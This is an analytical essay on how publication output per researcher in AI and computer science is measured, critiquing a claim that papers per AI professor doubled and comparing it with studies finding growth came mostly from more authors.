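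The list of professors comes from CSRankings, a website that ranks computer science departments by their papers at selected conferences. According to its *FAQ*, the site includes full-time, tenure-track academics who can supervise computer science doctorates on their own. Its own rankings use fractional counting, which divides each paper among all its authors, including students and company staff. The professor with three students would score 1.5 in those rankings but 3 by Chen and colleagues' method.

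Counting everybody who published avoids that problem but leaves out researchers who published nothing. In a field of 20 people where ten write three solo papers a year and ten write none, the average active author has three papers. If the other ten start writing one solo paper each, the average falls to two, even though half the field is writing more and nobody is writing less. Pressure to publish can therefore lower the average over active authors, which is supposed to help detect that pressure.

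A third approach is to count only people who stay in research. Fanelli and Larivière included only researchers whose papers spanned at least 15 years, because those who stopped earlier might not represent successful scientists. When they looked instead at the first eight years of careers, which included people who left sooner, they found a pronounced decline in individual output. The choice matters less for some questions, such as how fast the number of authors is growing. Blackburn, McKinley and Xie (2019), in *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science*, define an established author as someone whose papers span five or more calendar years. Between 1990 and 2012, the number of established authors grew by 10.6% a year, the same rate as all authors.

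Researchers who stay active tend to be more productive from the start. In Li and colleagues' data, authors from 2021 who were still active in 2025 had a mean fractional output of 0.70 in 2021, compared with 0.34 for those who were not. Another drawback of following the same people is that they become more senior. A student who writes one paper in 2021 may supervise three students by 2025 and be on three papers, without any change in how the field works.

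### Errors in the records

Counting papers per researcher requires telling researchers apart, but databases mostly have only their names. *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (She, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 65,241 papers from Chinese physics journals. The papers had 81,177 different author names in Chinese characters but only 68,601 in Pinyin, the Latin spelling that international databases use, because names such as 王伟, 王威 and 王维 all become "Wang Wei". Treating each name as one person would therefore make average output 18% higher in Pinyin than in characters.

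Treating different people with similar names as one author distorts paper counts most among the most prolific authors. *Distortive Effects of Initial-Based Name Disambiguation on Measurements of Large-Scale Coauthorship Networks* (2015) reports that a sample of biology papers had 28 authors with six or more publications. Identifying authors by surname and initials in the same data raised that number to 192.

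The opposite error splits one person into several. The computer science database dblp treats "J. Smith" and "John Smith" as different names, so a researcher with four papers could appear as two researchers with two each, unless someone notices. Staff at dblp make the final decision about who wrote what, but *Homonym Detection in Curated Bibliographies* (2018) says they receive too many new publications each day to check them all in detail.

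As a field grows, more people share each name, so the problem of merging them into one author probably gets worse. Output per author would then seem to rise even if it had not. Fanelli and Larivière reduced this risk by studying only people with at least three initials. When they checked 50 of them, 47 had no namesakes.

Li and colleagues found that cleaning and matching names in their arXiv data reduced the number of computer science authors in 2025 by 1.4%. This suggests that few people had been counted as more than one author. It does not show how many people with the same name are still counted as one author, because separating them would raise the number.

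Counts for recent years have a different error, because databases take time to add new papers. Suppose researchers publish 100 papers a year, but a database has so far added only 80 of last year's. Papers per professor will seem to have dropped by 20%, because the delay lowers the count of papers but not the count of professors. Li and colleagues therefore end their main dblp comparison in 2023.

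Measured output per professor also depends on which venues are counted. CSRankings does not include the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), so a professor who publishes mostly there could count fully as a machine learning professor but add few papers. Adding COLT would raise measured output per professor even if nobody wrote more papers. CSRankings also leaves out general science journals such as *Nature*, because dblp does not cover them.

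Blackburn and colleagues' data show how much the choice of venues can affect measured growth. They studied conferences and workshops sponsored by the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. The total number of papers at these venues grew 9.3% a year from 1990 to 2012, enough for a sevenfold increase. At ten leading conferences, the median growth was 4.1% a year, which would give a 2.4-fold increase over the same period. Much of the difference came from new venues.

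Authors can also switch from venues that a database doesn't cover to ones that it does. Fanelli and Larivière found that output per researcher in Italy, Spain and Portugal had risen quickly since the 1980s. They think this is mainly because researchers switched from national journals to English-language journals, which the database they used covered better.

Counting preprints, submissions or accepted papers gives different totals. If a researcher posts a paper on arXiv, and two conferences reject it before a third accepts it, the paper counts as one preprint, three submissions and one accepted paper. Li and colleagues count ICLR submissions separately for each year, so a paper resubmitted the next year counts again. They count an arXiv preprint only once, however many times its authors revise it.

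Another problem with counting preprints is that the total rises when researchers start posting papers they would previously have published only at a conference, even if they write no more than before. From 2010 to 2023, the number of computer science papers on arXiv grew 12.3-fold, while the number of formal publications in dblp only doubled. Over the same period, the share of dblp's active authors who also had a preprint on arXiv rose by 25 percentage points.

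### Papers are not hours of work

Even perfect records would not measure how much work researchers do. If ten people each spend six months on a large project and publish one paper together, each gets a fractional credit of 0.1. A researcher who spends two months on a small solo paper gets a credit of 1, ten times as much for a third of the time. If a field moves from small papers to large projects, fractional output will fall even if everybody works as hard as before. Fanelli and Larivière accept that the effort behind each paper may have increased over time, so researchers could be under growing pressure without publishing more.

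Blackburn and colleagues argue that universities should not divide credit at all when deciding whom to hire or promote, and should give people extra credit for successful joint work. They found that papers at eight of the ten leading conferences they studied had significantly more authors than other papers in the same subfield. This correlation does not prove that larger teams produce better papers, since well-funded groups may have both more members and more success. Whole counting is also flawed as a measure of work, because it gives the same credit to someone who ran the experiments for a year and someone who commented on a draft.

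Luo estimates the effort per paper by dividing the number of effective faculty by the number of papers. The main assumption is that the average professor puts in the same research effort each year in every field. On that basis, a programming languages paper takes about five times as much effort as a machine learning paper, while a computer vision paper takes slightly less effort than a machine learning paper. Luo warns that the number of graduate students and grants also affects the result.

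Chen and colleagues interpret a rise in papers per professor as a sign that researchers are working at a pace they cannot keep up. Luo's assumption would imply that each paper takes less work. The rise could also mean that professors have more students. Deciding between these explanations would require data on the size of research groups and the hours people spend on each paper.

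## The finding that papers per AI professor have doubled

Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025) call output per person in AI "increasingly untenable" in *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!*, a position paper by researchers at the National University of Singapore. They calculate that AI researchers produced over 4.5 papers per person in 2024, double the rate of a decade earlier and over twice the rate in the rest of computer science. They project that the rate will pass six papers a year by 2030 (95% interval: 6.34 to 8.30) and one a month by the 2040s.

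Chen and colleagues base the calculation on data from the CSRankings website. They count the papers published each year from 2015 to 2024 at 13 conferences in five areas: general AI, computer vision, machine learning, natural language processing, and the web and information retrieval. The 2024 total is 21,400. They divide each year's total by effective faculty, which counts professors by splitting each one evenly among the areas they publish in. By this measure, the number of AI professors nearly doubled over the decade.

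If the number of professors and the number of papers per professor both doubled, the total number of papers roughly quadrupled. Even by this measure, about half of the growth came from having more professors.

Other data confirm that the number of papers rose steeply. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, counted 1,206 papers at five of the 13 conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. Part of that tenfold rise is due to the starting year, because IJCAI did not meet in 2014. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by starting in 2015. The number of AI professors they divide by is the weaker part of their calculation.

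### Who wrote the papers

Chen and colleagues call the result a "per-author" rate in their abstract, but their formula divides the number of papers by the number of professors. At 4.5 papers each, 21,400 papers would come from about 4,750 professors. Far more people than that wrote the papers, including students and company researchers, whom the formula doesn't count.

In the same paper, Chen and colleagues estimated carbon emissions from flights to NeurIPS 2024. To do this, they counted the first authors on its 4,037 papers and found 3,836 different people, or 1.05 papers each. This one conference had four-fifths as many first authors as there were professors in all of AI.

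Li and colleagues, who share a co-author with Chen and colleagues, counted every author of AI preprints. They found that growth in the number of authors accounted for 102.7% of the growth in papers, which means output per author fell slightly.

Chen and colleagues do not say how they credit joint papers, but their total suggests they count each paper once, whoever wrote it. Luo reports 9,364 papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS alone in 2024. CSRankings' own fractional counting would produce a much smaller total because it excludes students' shares of each paper.

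If each paper counts once, 4.5 is the number of papers divided by the number of professors, not the average length of a professor's publication list. Suppose a field has three professors and six papers. Two of the papers were written at a company with no professor as an author, and the other four have two professors each. The ratio is two papers per professor, but the professors' lists average 2.7 papers.

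Papers from companies and from universities missing from CSRankings raise the ratio even if no professor writes more. Luo found professors from 646 universities in the data and notes that the list is not exhaustive. If companies and unlisted universities wrote a larger share of AI papers in 2024 than in 2015, part of the doubling came from papers that the counted professors didn't write. Chen and colleagues could test this by removing every paper without a listed professor and recalculating the ratio.

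### Which professors count

Luo identified 30,402 professors in CSRankings, but the effective faculty in all 27 areas of computer science add up to only about 12,700. This is probably because professors count only if they published at a listed conference during Luo's study period, 2019 to 2023.

The length of that period affects the result. Luo counts about 5,700 effective faculty in five AI areas, roughly 950 more than Chen and colleagues' figures imply for 2024, even though the field was growing. Chen and colleagues probably count professors separately for each year, which excludes anyone without an AI paper that year. Dividing the 21,400 papers from 2024 by Luo's count gives 3.8 papers per professor instead of 4.5.

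CSRankings' maintainers also move professors from its list to a separate folder when they retire, join a company or leave academia, according to *Computer Science Rankings*, the guide to its data. If Chen and colleagues applied a recent list to all ten years, two errors would bias the result in opposite directions.

Suppose that 40 professors and their groups published 100 papers in 2015, or 2.5 papers per professor. If ten of the professors have since retired, a recent list contains only 30 of them, so the rate for 2015 appears to be 3.3 and the increase since then looks too small. A recent list also includes people who were students in 2015 and became professors later. If nobody had retired but 20 of these former students had papers in 2015, counting them as professors would lower the rate to 1.7 and make the increase look too large. The effect on the actual figures depends on how many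 professors retired and how many students with papers later became professors.

Splitting professors among areas can also change the result. A professor with four machine learning papers and no others counts as one machine learning professor with four papers. If the same person adds a robotics paper, they count as half a professor in machine learning, and their output there doubles to eight papers per professor (4 ÷ 0.5), even though they wrote no more machine learning papers.

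This method also complicates another of Chen and colleagues' findings, that the number of effective faculty in systems and theory fell from 2023 to 2024. They suggest that AI may be drawing professors away from other fields, but a systems professor who publishes a single paper at NeurIPS counts as half an AI professor even if they do as much systems research as before.

### Which conferences count

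CSRankings gives no points for papers outside its listed conferences, as the blog post *a few thoughts on csrankings org* (2017) explains. In *CSRankings*, Fournier-Viger objects that the site ignores journals, which matter more than conferences in several countries, and that it excluded KDD, a leading data mining conference, by default. CSRankings now lists the society behind KDD under machine learning, but KDD is not one of Chen and colleagues' 13 conferences.

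Chen and colleagues use the same 13 conferences throughout, so changes to the CSRankings list do not cause jumps in their results. But researchers can still switch to these conferences from other venues. ICLR, which was still young in 2015, has probably attracted many papers that would once have gone to journals or unlisted conferences.

The choice of conferences also affects the comparison with other fields. Dividing Luo's totals for 2019 to 2023 by effective faculty, and then by five years, gives these rates:

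| Area | Papers | Effective faculty | Papers per professor a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 16,751 | 1,046 | 3.2 |
| Robotics | 11,708 | 758 | 3.1 |
| Machine learning | 22,851 | 1,717 | 2.7 |
| Natural language processing | 9,420 | 767 | 2.5 |
| General AI | 11,662 | 1,655 | 1.4 |
| Web and information retrieval | 2,854 | 513 | 1.1 |
| All five AI areas | 63,538 | 5,697 | 2.2 |
| All non-AI areas, including robotics | 39,676 | 6,986 | 1.1 |

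AI professors also publish about twice as much as other computer scientists in these figures, so the gap does not depend on Chen and colleagues' calculation. But robotics, which CSRankings does not count as AI, has a higher rate than machine learning. Web and information retrieval, which it does count as AI, has a rate no higher than the non-AI average.

Some of these differences come from how selective the conferences are. Fournier-Viger puts the acceptance rate at ICRA, a large robotics conference, at about 49%, compared with around 10% at some conferences in other areas. A professor who submits ten papers would have about five in the data at the first rate and about one at the second.

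### Why the projection to 2030 is weak

Chen and colleagues conclude that output is growing exponentially, meaning by a similar percentage each year. They fit an exponential curve to the ten yearly values and report an R² of 0.978 in their discussion of output per professor, where 1 would mean the curve matches the data perfectly.

An exponential curve fits almost any steady rise with a high R² when there are only ten data points and the total increase is only a doubling. If output had grown linearly, by 0.25 papers a year from 2.25 in 2015 to 4.5 in 2024, an exponential curve fitted to it would still have an R² of 0.99, higher than the one Chen and colleagues report. Linear and exponential growth are hard to tell apart within the decade, but they soon diverge afterwards.

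| Year | Papers per professor, same amount added each year | Papers per professor, same percentage added each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 2020 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| 2024 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2030 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| 2040 | 8.5 | 15.4 |

*The numbers are an illustration, using a doubling from 2015 to 2024.*

The straight line gives 6.0 papers per professor in 2030, below the 95% interval. The interval allows for scatter around an exponential curve, but not for the possibility that growth isn't exponential. On the straight line, professors would not reach one paper a month until 2054.

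Chen and colleagues write that the total number of papers grew especially fast in 2023 and 2024, probably because of large language models. If they are right, the cause of the growth changed near the end of the period, so the earlier years are a poor guide to what comes next and the projection could be too low. ICLR accepted 45% more papers in 2026 than in 2025, a much faster rise than the curve implies, but we can't infer from one conference how the number of papers per professor changed.

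Their projection for the total number of papers does not fit easily with the one for output per professor. The 95% lower bound for the total is 66,572 papers in 2030. Even if each professor produced 8.30 papers, the top of the interval for output per professor, the field would need about 8,000 effective faculty, nearly 70% more than in 2024. At the middle of that interval, it would need over 9,000, almost double the 2024 number in six years. Many professors from other areas would have to start publishing in AI, or universities would have to hire much faster than before.

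### From more papers to "untenable"

The number of papers at leading AI conferences has grown faster than the number of professors in CSRankings. Companies and universities it doesn't list may account for some of the difference. The rest comes from professors supervising more papers each, but it is unclear from these figures whether their groups are larger, each student publishes more, or both.

Supervising more papers could become a serious problem. Suppose a professor has 90 working days a year to help with papers. Each paper gets 40 days if there are 2.25 a year, 20 days if there are 4.5, and seven and a half if there are 12. Twenty days may be plenty if experienced students and postdocs do most of the work, but far too little if the students are beginners who need help with every step. It also matters whether the professor keeps to 90 days or gives up evenings and weekends to supervise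 the extra papers.

The average can also double without most professors publishing more. If nine in ten professors stayed at 2.25 papers a year and the other tenth went up to almost 25 each, the average would still double to 4.5. Any unsustainable pace would then be limited to that small group.

Chen and colleagues argue that the rise in output signals a "potential collapse" in what individual researchers can sustain. But output per professor was still rising in 2024, the last year of their data, so researchers had not yet reached a limit. Their direct evidence of distress is an analysis of Reddit threads, which does not include how many papers the people posting had written.

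To show that the pace cannot be sustained, researchers would need to follow the same professors for several years and record their papers, group sizes and working hours. They would then need to find that professors whose workload per paper or per student rose most were more likely to burn out, leave research or publish work with serious errors. If professors who are publishing more mostly have larger groups and work the same hours, the doubling would be weak evidence about whether individuals can keep going.

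## The finding that most of the growth comes from more authors

Researchers who count everyone who writes papers, not just professors, have mostly found that the number of papers grows because the number of authors does. Two studies, one of science as a whole and one of computer science, showed this before the current argument about AI began.

### Two earlier studies

Fanelli and Larivière wanted to know whether pressure to publish had led scientists to split their results into more, smaller papers, a practice known as "salami slicing". If it had, each scientist should be publishing more than before. They used Web of Science, a large database of academic publications, to follow 41,427 researchers from all disciplines through the first 15 years of their careers. These researchers had published their first papers between 1900 and 1998.

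In most disciplines, publication lists grew longer after 1980, but the number of co-authors grew faster. Scientists had almost no co-authors at the start of the century. By the end they had between two and seven on average, except in the arts and humanities. After adjusting for co-authors, Fanelli and Larivière found that output per researcher was highest in the first half of the century and then declined overall.

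The pattern was much the same for first-author papers, a count that does not depend on how credit is divided. Researchers who started in 1998 were first author on about two fewer papers in 15 years than those who started in 1950. The main exceptions after 1980 were chemistry, where the number rose from about three to five, and earth and space science, where it rose from about four to six.

The likely errors in the data strengthen this result, because they would make output per researcher seem to rise, and measured output still did not. Web of Science covers recent literature more fully than older literature, and two people are more easily mistaken for one when there are more scientists.

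Fanelli and Larivière suggest that researchers may have responded to pressure to publish by joining more collaborations, which lengthens everyone's publication list without extra work. In surveys, scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom report some of the strongest pressure. They also had some of the highest output per person, but that output had not increased since 1980.

The study offers little direct evidence about AI, because its last group of researchers reached their fifteenth year in 2012 and it does not report computer science separately. It also leaves out the later careers of senior scientists. In Retraction Watch's *Researchers’ productivity hasn’t increased in a century, study suggests* (2016), Ferric Fang of the University of Washington called this omission the study's most serious flaw. He argued that senior researchers, who in some fields are listed as last author,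 are under the heaviest pressure. Fanelli replied that there was no sign of researchers publishing more as last authors, but accepted that heads of laboratories might be publishing more papers by having many junior colleagues. Such an increase would show up in papers per professor, the measure that doubled in AI.

Blackburn and colleagues studied computer science conferences and workshops sponsored by the Association for Computing Machinery. These published 2,650 papers in 1990 and 14,521 in 2012, a 5.5-fold increase. The number of authors rose 7.3-fold, from 4,865 to 35,725. Papers per author therefore fell from 0.54 to 0.41, and the growth in authors accounts for 117% of the growth in papers.

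The average author still appeared on slightly more papers, up from 1.2 a year to 1.4, because the average number of authors per paper rose from 2.1 to 3.4. When credit for each paper is split equally among its authors, the median author's output fell from 0.5 papers a year to 0.33, as the typical author went from one paper a year with one co-author to one with two.

These data leave out conferences that the association did not sponsor, including NeurIPS and ICML. A researcher who began sending papers to those conferences as well would seem no more productive than before. The data also stop in 2012, before most of the growth in AI.

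### What Li and colleagues measured

Li and colleagues extended the evidence to 2025 in a paper from October 2026. Bingsheng He is an author of both this paper and the position paper by Chen and colleagues, and Zhaomin Wu, who co-wrote the new paper, gave feedback on the position paper. Even so, Li and colleagues neither cite the position paper nor explain why their result looks so different.

They use three sources, one for each stage at which a paper can be counted:

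- **Preprints.** The main source is arXiv, with 852,481 computer science preprints by 787,999 people from 2010 to 2025.
- **Formal publications.** The dblp database adds about 5.1 million journal and conference papers from the same years.
- **Submissions.** ICLR's records cover everything authors submitted to the conference from its 2017 edition to its 2025 edition, whether or not ICLR accepted it.

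A preprint counts as AI if it is listed under at least one of eight arXiv categories, including machine learning, computer vision, language and robotics. This definition is broad enough to include a paper by hospital doctors on reading scans, if they also listed it under computer vision.

To measure long-run growth, Li and colleagues compare the average for 2010 to 2012 with the average for 2023 to 2025, so that one unusual year matters less. They then split the growth in papers into growth in the number of authors and growth in output per author.

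At the reported growth rates, the yearly number of computer science preprints rose about 12-fold and the number of authors about 14-fold. In the AI categories, papers rose about 42-fold and authors about 46-fold. Author growth accounts for 102.7% of the growth in AI papers under fractional counting and 97.4% under first-author counting. In the first-author count, the remaining 2.6% corresponds to a rise of about 10% in papers per first author over 13 years.

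AI writing tools spread between 2022 and 2025. Over that period, author growth accounted for 98.9% of the growth in computer science papers under fractional counting and 91.1% under first-author counting. Output per author therefore contributed little, though more than in the long run. Li and colleagues give no separate figure for AI in these years. The AI categories supplied about 70% of the long-run growth in computer science preprints, so a very different pattern in AI would probably have shown up in the total, but a modest difference might not have.

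### Longer lists, larger teams

| Source | Papers on the average author's list | Authors per paper | Fractional output per author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science preprints | +53.1% | +80.0% | −14.9% |
| AI preprints | +69.5% | +87.2% | −9.5% |
| Mathematics preprints | +3.7% | +25.4% | −17.3% |
| Physics preprints | +17.7% | +55.4% | −24.3% |
| dblp, 2010 to 2023 | +9.9% | +34.8% | −18.5% |
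| ICLR submissions, 2017 to 2025 | +37.3% | +43.7% | −4.5% |

*Changes reported by Li and colleagues. Rows for preprints compare 2010–2012 with 2023–2025.*

In computer science as a whole, the average author's output rose from 1.54 preprints a year to 2.36, while the average team grew from 2.64 people to 4.75. Every other source in the table also shows more papers per author but lower fractional output. Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, found that the average number of papers per author rose steadily across all fields until 2020, along with the number of authors per article.

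Author lists have grown unusually fast in AI. A hiring committee that counts every paper on a CV in full would conclude that AI researchers have become far more productive, while mathematicians' productivity has hardly changed. Under fractional counting, which divides credit for each paper among its authors, output per researcher fell in both fields.

Part of the growth in AI researchers' publication lists probably reflects the wider use of preprints. In dblp, which counts only formal publications, the average author's list grew by 9.9%. That figure is for all of computer science, so the increase for AI could well be larger.

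### Who the additional authors are

An additional author is not always a new researcher. About three-quarters of the people who first posted a computer science preprint between 2010 and 2024 had already published something elsewhere, most often in computer science. Another 26,104 came from other fields in 2024. Of these, 40% had worked mostly in the life sciences and medicine, and 35% in engineering.

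The mix of newcomers to arXiv has changed, however. The yearly number who had already published in computer science rose 6.9-fold from 2010 to 2024, while the number from other fields and the number with no earlier publications on record each rose about 20-fold.

Some authors were new to arXiv but not to publishing, so records of formal publications are a useful check. In dblp, the yearly number of papers grew about 1.7-fold between 2010–2012 and 2021–2023, and the number of authors grew about 2.1-fold. This growth is much smaller than on arXiv, but the number of authors still grew faster than the number of papers.

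Longer author lists also increase the number of authors. In 2025, 57% of people posting their first computer science preprint had a fractional output below a quarter of a paper, up from 47% in 2021. Among all authors with output that low, nine in ten had only one paper, and it listed at least five names. Some of them presumably would not have been authors if teams had stayed small.

Counting only first authors largely avoids this problem, because each paper has just one. The number of distinct first authors on AI papers rose about 38-fold, so longer author lists can explain only a small part of the growth in authors.

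More than half of the people who posted a computer science preprint in 2021 posted none in 2025. Li and colleagues also followed people who first published in computer science between 2010 and 2022. Of those who started with an experienced co-author, 71% published again within three years, compared with 52% of those whose co-authors were all newcomers too. Students who find an experienced co-author may already be more committed or have better resources, so the difference does not prove that such co-authors keep people in research.

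Counting authors also leaves out researchers who publish nothing, and including them can reverse the result. *The Strain on Scientific Publishing* (Hanson, Gómez Barreiro and colleagues, 2024) compares the number of articles with the number of practising scientists. Two large databases held about 47% more articles for 2022 than for 2016, while the number of scientists had grown little, if at all. The paper concludes that each scientist's publication workload has increased dramatically.

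Both results can be right if a larger share of scientists now publishes each year. Suppose a department has 100 researchers, 50 of whom write one solo paper each. If pressure leads another 25 to do the same, papers per active author stay at one, so the whole increase counts as author growth, but papers per researcher rise from 0.5 to 0.75. Li and colleagues' result therefore does not rule out pressure as a cause. Checking this would require a yearly count of everyone who does AI research, whether they publish or not.

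### Why the average stood still while experienced authors published more

Li and colleagues divide computer science preprint authors from 2021 and 2025 into four groups. Multiplying the size of each group by its mean fractional output gives the number of papers it produced.

| Group | Authors | Mean output, 2021 | Mean output, 2025 | Papers, 2021 | Papers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active in both years | 68,081 | 0.699 | 0.988 | 47,600 | 67,300 |
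| Active in 2021 only | 87,539 | 0.342 | – | 29,900 | – |
| New since 2021 | 203,928 | – | 0.328 | – | 66,900 |
| Returning after a gap | 36,574 | – | 0.493 | – | 18,000 |
| All active in 2021 | 155,620 | 0.498 | – | 77,500 | – |
| All active in 2025 | 308,583 | – | 0.493 | – | 152,200 |

*Numbers of papers are rounded.*

Authors active in both years increased their output by 41%. Mean output across all authors still slipped from 0.498 to 0.493, because these continuing authors fell from 44% of all authors to 22%. Newcomers made up two-thirds of authors in 2025 and on average produced only a third as much as continuing authors.

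Continuing authors produced about 19,700 more papers in 2025 than in 2021, which is 26% of the net increase. If their output had stayed at 0.699, the overall mean would have dropped to 0.43. The 98.9% figure hides their contribution because the split into authors and output per author compares only overall averages, and newcomers pulled the average down by about as much as continuing authors pushed it up.

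The average person who stayed in the field from 2021 to 2025 publishes more, but the average active author does not, at least under fractional counting.

### Whether seniority explains the rise

Continuing authors were also four years more senior in 2025, which on its own could have raised their output.

*The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory* (Way, Morgan and colleagues, 2016) examined how output changes over a career, using the hiring dates and publication records of 2,453 computer science professors in the United States and Canada. After adjustment for the general rise in publishing, average output rose for about five years after a professor was hired, declined slowly for another five and then stayed roughly level. Only about a fifth of individual professors followed the conventional pattern of a quick rise and slow decline, so the average is a poor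 guide to any one career. But a group with many students and new professors should still publish more after four years, unlike a group of older professors.

The most direct test would be to compare how much everyone active in 2017 published that year and in 2021. If their output also rose by about 40%, the later rise would be ordinary career progress. Li and colleagues do not report mean output for continuing authors in any earlier period. Blackburn and colleagues found that established authors' output rose from 1.4 papers a year in 1990 to 1.7 in 2012, but the figures cover different people in each year, so they don't measure how one person's output grows.

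The overall mean gives indirect evidence that researchers who stayed in the field were raising their output in the 2010s too. So many newcomers joined in the four years after 2021 that the mean would have fallen by 14% without the increase among continuing authors. Over the 13 years of the long-run comparison, it fell by only 14.9%, even though the number of authors grew faster, by about 23% a year compared with 19% after 2021. This inference assumes that newcomers were as far below average then as they are now and that a similar share of authors left. If so, a good part of the 41% increase is normal.

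Researchers usually move from first author to last as they begin to supervise, so seniority alone should lower their first-author output. Li and colleagues sorted authors into 20 groups by how much they had published from 2018 to 2020. In every group, the members who were still first authors published more first-author papers on average in 2025 than in 2021. Leaving out people who had stopped being first authors makes the rise look larger than it would for everyone, but it is still hard to attribute all of it to seniority.

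Most likely, seniority explains some of the 41% and a real change in the field explains the rest. How much each contributes is unknown, so the 41% is not a reliable measure of how much faster people now work.

### Widening gaps between similar researchers

The increase was also very uneven. Li and colleagues looked at first authors who were in the top 5% by output in 2018–2020 and had first-author papers in both 2021 and 2025. Their mean output rose by about a third, but the median stayed at two papers a year, while output at the ninetieth percentile rose by two-thirds.

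A mean can rise like this without the typical person publishing more. Suppose five researchers write 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4 papers in one year, and 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 a few years later. The mean rises by a third, from 2.4 to 3.2, mostly because of one person, while the median stays at two.

The top 5% under fractional counting show a similar split. Of those who continued, 56% increased their output and 43% reduced it. The mean again rose by about a third, while the median rose by less than a tenth.

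Li and colleagues calculated that growing differences within the 20 groups, whose members had similar records a few years before, accounted for about nine-tenths of the increase in variance from 2021 to 2025. Growing differences between the groups accounted for the other tenth. Inequality among continuing authors increased in all 20 groups under both counting rules.

Inequality among all authors rose more from 2021 to 2025 than in any other four-year period since 2010. Seniority cannot easily account for that, because people were growing more senior in the earlier years too. A change in the mix of newcomers and experienced authors might explain part of it.

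Among professors, output had been growing more equal over the long term. Way and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone publishes the same amount and approaches 1 when one person publishes everything. The coefficient fell from 0.62 in the 1970s to 0.40 in the 2000s. They suggest that less productive professors may have caught up as more universities turned to research, or that universities had become more selective about output. The two studies cover different people, so it is unclear whether the trend among professors has also reversed.

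Li and colleagues mention unequal access to AI tools, computing power and the skills to use them as possible causes of the recent change, but they did not test these explanations. They also warn employers and funders against raising their expectations in line with the average. An employer who did so would be asking researchers for a third more papers, even though the typical researcher, even in the top group, publishes no more than before.

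### How papers per professor can double at the same time

The doubling per professor and the flat or falling output per author are compatible. For any set of papers,

papers per professor = papers per author × authors per professor.

Suppose a field has 100 professors, 1,000 authors and 500 papers a year. Ten years later it has 200 professors, 4,400 authors and 2,000 papers. Papers per professor have doubled from 5 to 10, while papers per author have fallen from 0.50 to 0.45. The number of authors per professor has grown from 10 to 22.

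If papers per professor in AI doubled while papers per author fell by 4.5% (as at ICLR) or 9.5% (as in AI preprints), the number of authors per professor must have grown 2.1-fold or 2.2-fold, respectively. This estimate is rough because Chen and colleagues counted accepted papers at 13 conferences from 2015 to 2024, while Li and colleagues counted preprints and submissions over different years. Counting the authors at those 13 conferences would resolve the uncertainty.

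There is older evidence that the number of students per professor has risen. Blackburn and colleagues cite a survey of 104 computing departments in North America, which had 2,714 tenure-track professors in 2003 and 3,176 in 2014. The number of doctorates these departments awarded each year rose from 670 to 1,404, or from 25 to 44 per 100 professors.

They took this to mean that professors had more work, but also wrote that professors were not publishing more. Their data do not support the second point well, because they did not separate professors from other established authors. Way and colleagues did study professors, and found that the average number of papers each published per year had been rising for decades, by 0.7 to 1.2 papers per decade depending on the prestige of the department. They gave each professor full credit for every coauthored paper, so some of the rise reflects larger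 teams. Their sample also included only people who were still professors in 2011, which makes the earliest years less reliable. Still, the recent rise in papers per AI professor seems to continue a trend that began long before 2015.

The number of authors per professor can rise without research groups getting larger, since the additional authors may work at companies or unlisted universities, or may be doctors and engineers who contribute to one AI paper. If most of them are outside professors' groups, the doubling is weak evidence about professors' workload. Neither study separates these authors from the professors' own students.

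### The surge after 2025

Li and colleagues' preprint data run to the end of 2025, but their conference data end with ICLR 2025, for which authors submitted papers in the autumn of 2024. The conference data therefore miss the sharp rise in submissions that ICLR reported for 2026 and the even larger one for 2027, when submissions more than doubled.

The number of computer science authors on arXiv took four years to double. For author growth to also explain the latest jump at ICLR, the number of people submitting would have had to roughly double in one year. That could have happened, since researchers who used to submit elsewhere may have switched to ICLR, and some papers are resubmissions. Alternatively, the same people may now be submitting far more papers each.

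ICML 2026 received 0.32 submissions per author. If ICML 2027 receives many more papers and that ratio stays about the same, the growth will again have come mainly from more authors. A sharp rise in the ratio would mean that output per person has started to drive the growth, which does not appear in any of the data up to 2025.

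## The most prolific authors

A few AI researchers have more papers at a single conference than most of their colleagues publish in several years. They raise the average for continuing authors, and people often cite them as evidence that the field's pace is out of control.

### How many there are

*Publication Trends in Artificial Intelligence Conferences* (Azad and Banu, 2024) examines about a decade of papers from 11 AI conferences. It defines a prolific author as someone with at least five papers at one conference in one year. Over 250 people met this standard at NeurIPS 2023, about 2% of its authors, and over 250 met it at the 2024 Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR). Some authors have had more than 20 papers at a single CVPR, and one person had over 80 across the 11 conferences in 2023. Someone who worked 260 days that year on nothing but those papers would have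 had about three days for each.

The number of prolific authors rose at most of the conferences, but not at IJCAI, which since 2018 has set a limit of between six and ten submissions per author, according to *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections* (2025). Azad and Banu chose five papers as their threshold because no author had more than five accepted under IJCAI's limit of eight. This threshold was almost certain to make IJCAI look more balanced than the other conferences.

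According to ICLR's own figures, fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than 20 papers in 2026, and many of them had acceptance rates well below the conference average. Nobody had more than 20 papers accepted.

Counts based on names alone are less reliable. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* lists 21 papers under the most frequent name, which conflicts with ICLR's statement. Its *CVPR 2025 Venue Overview* lists 20 accepted papers under the most frequent name. CVPR allowed each person 25 submissions that year and accepted 22% of all submissions. A single author would have needed an acceptance rate of at least 80%, so it is more likely that several people share the name.

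Prolific authors have also become more common in computer science as a whole. Edré Quintão Moreira and colleagues at the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil found that 38 authors had more than 19 articles in dblp in 2010, and 540 did in 2020, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Study evaluates the output of computer scientists who publish far more articles*. The most articles by one author in a single year rose from 37 to 127. The magazine says the 540 were 6% of researchers in dblp, which cannot be right, because it also reports that 99% of researchers in dblp published fewer than ten articles a year.

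A more recent blog post, *Prolific authors and why they’re a problem*, reports that 361 authors in dblp had over 100 papers in one year, probably 2025. Five had more than 365, or over one a day. Some of these records may also combine papers by several people.

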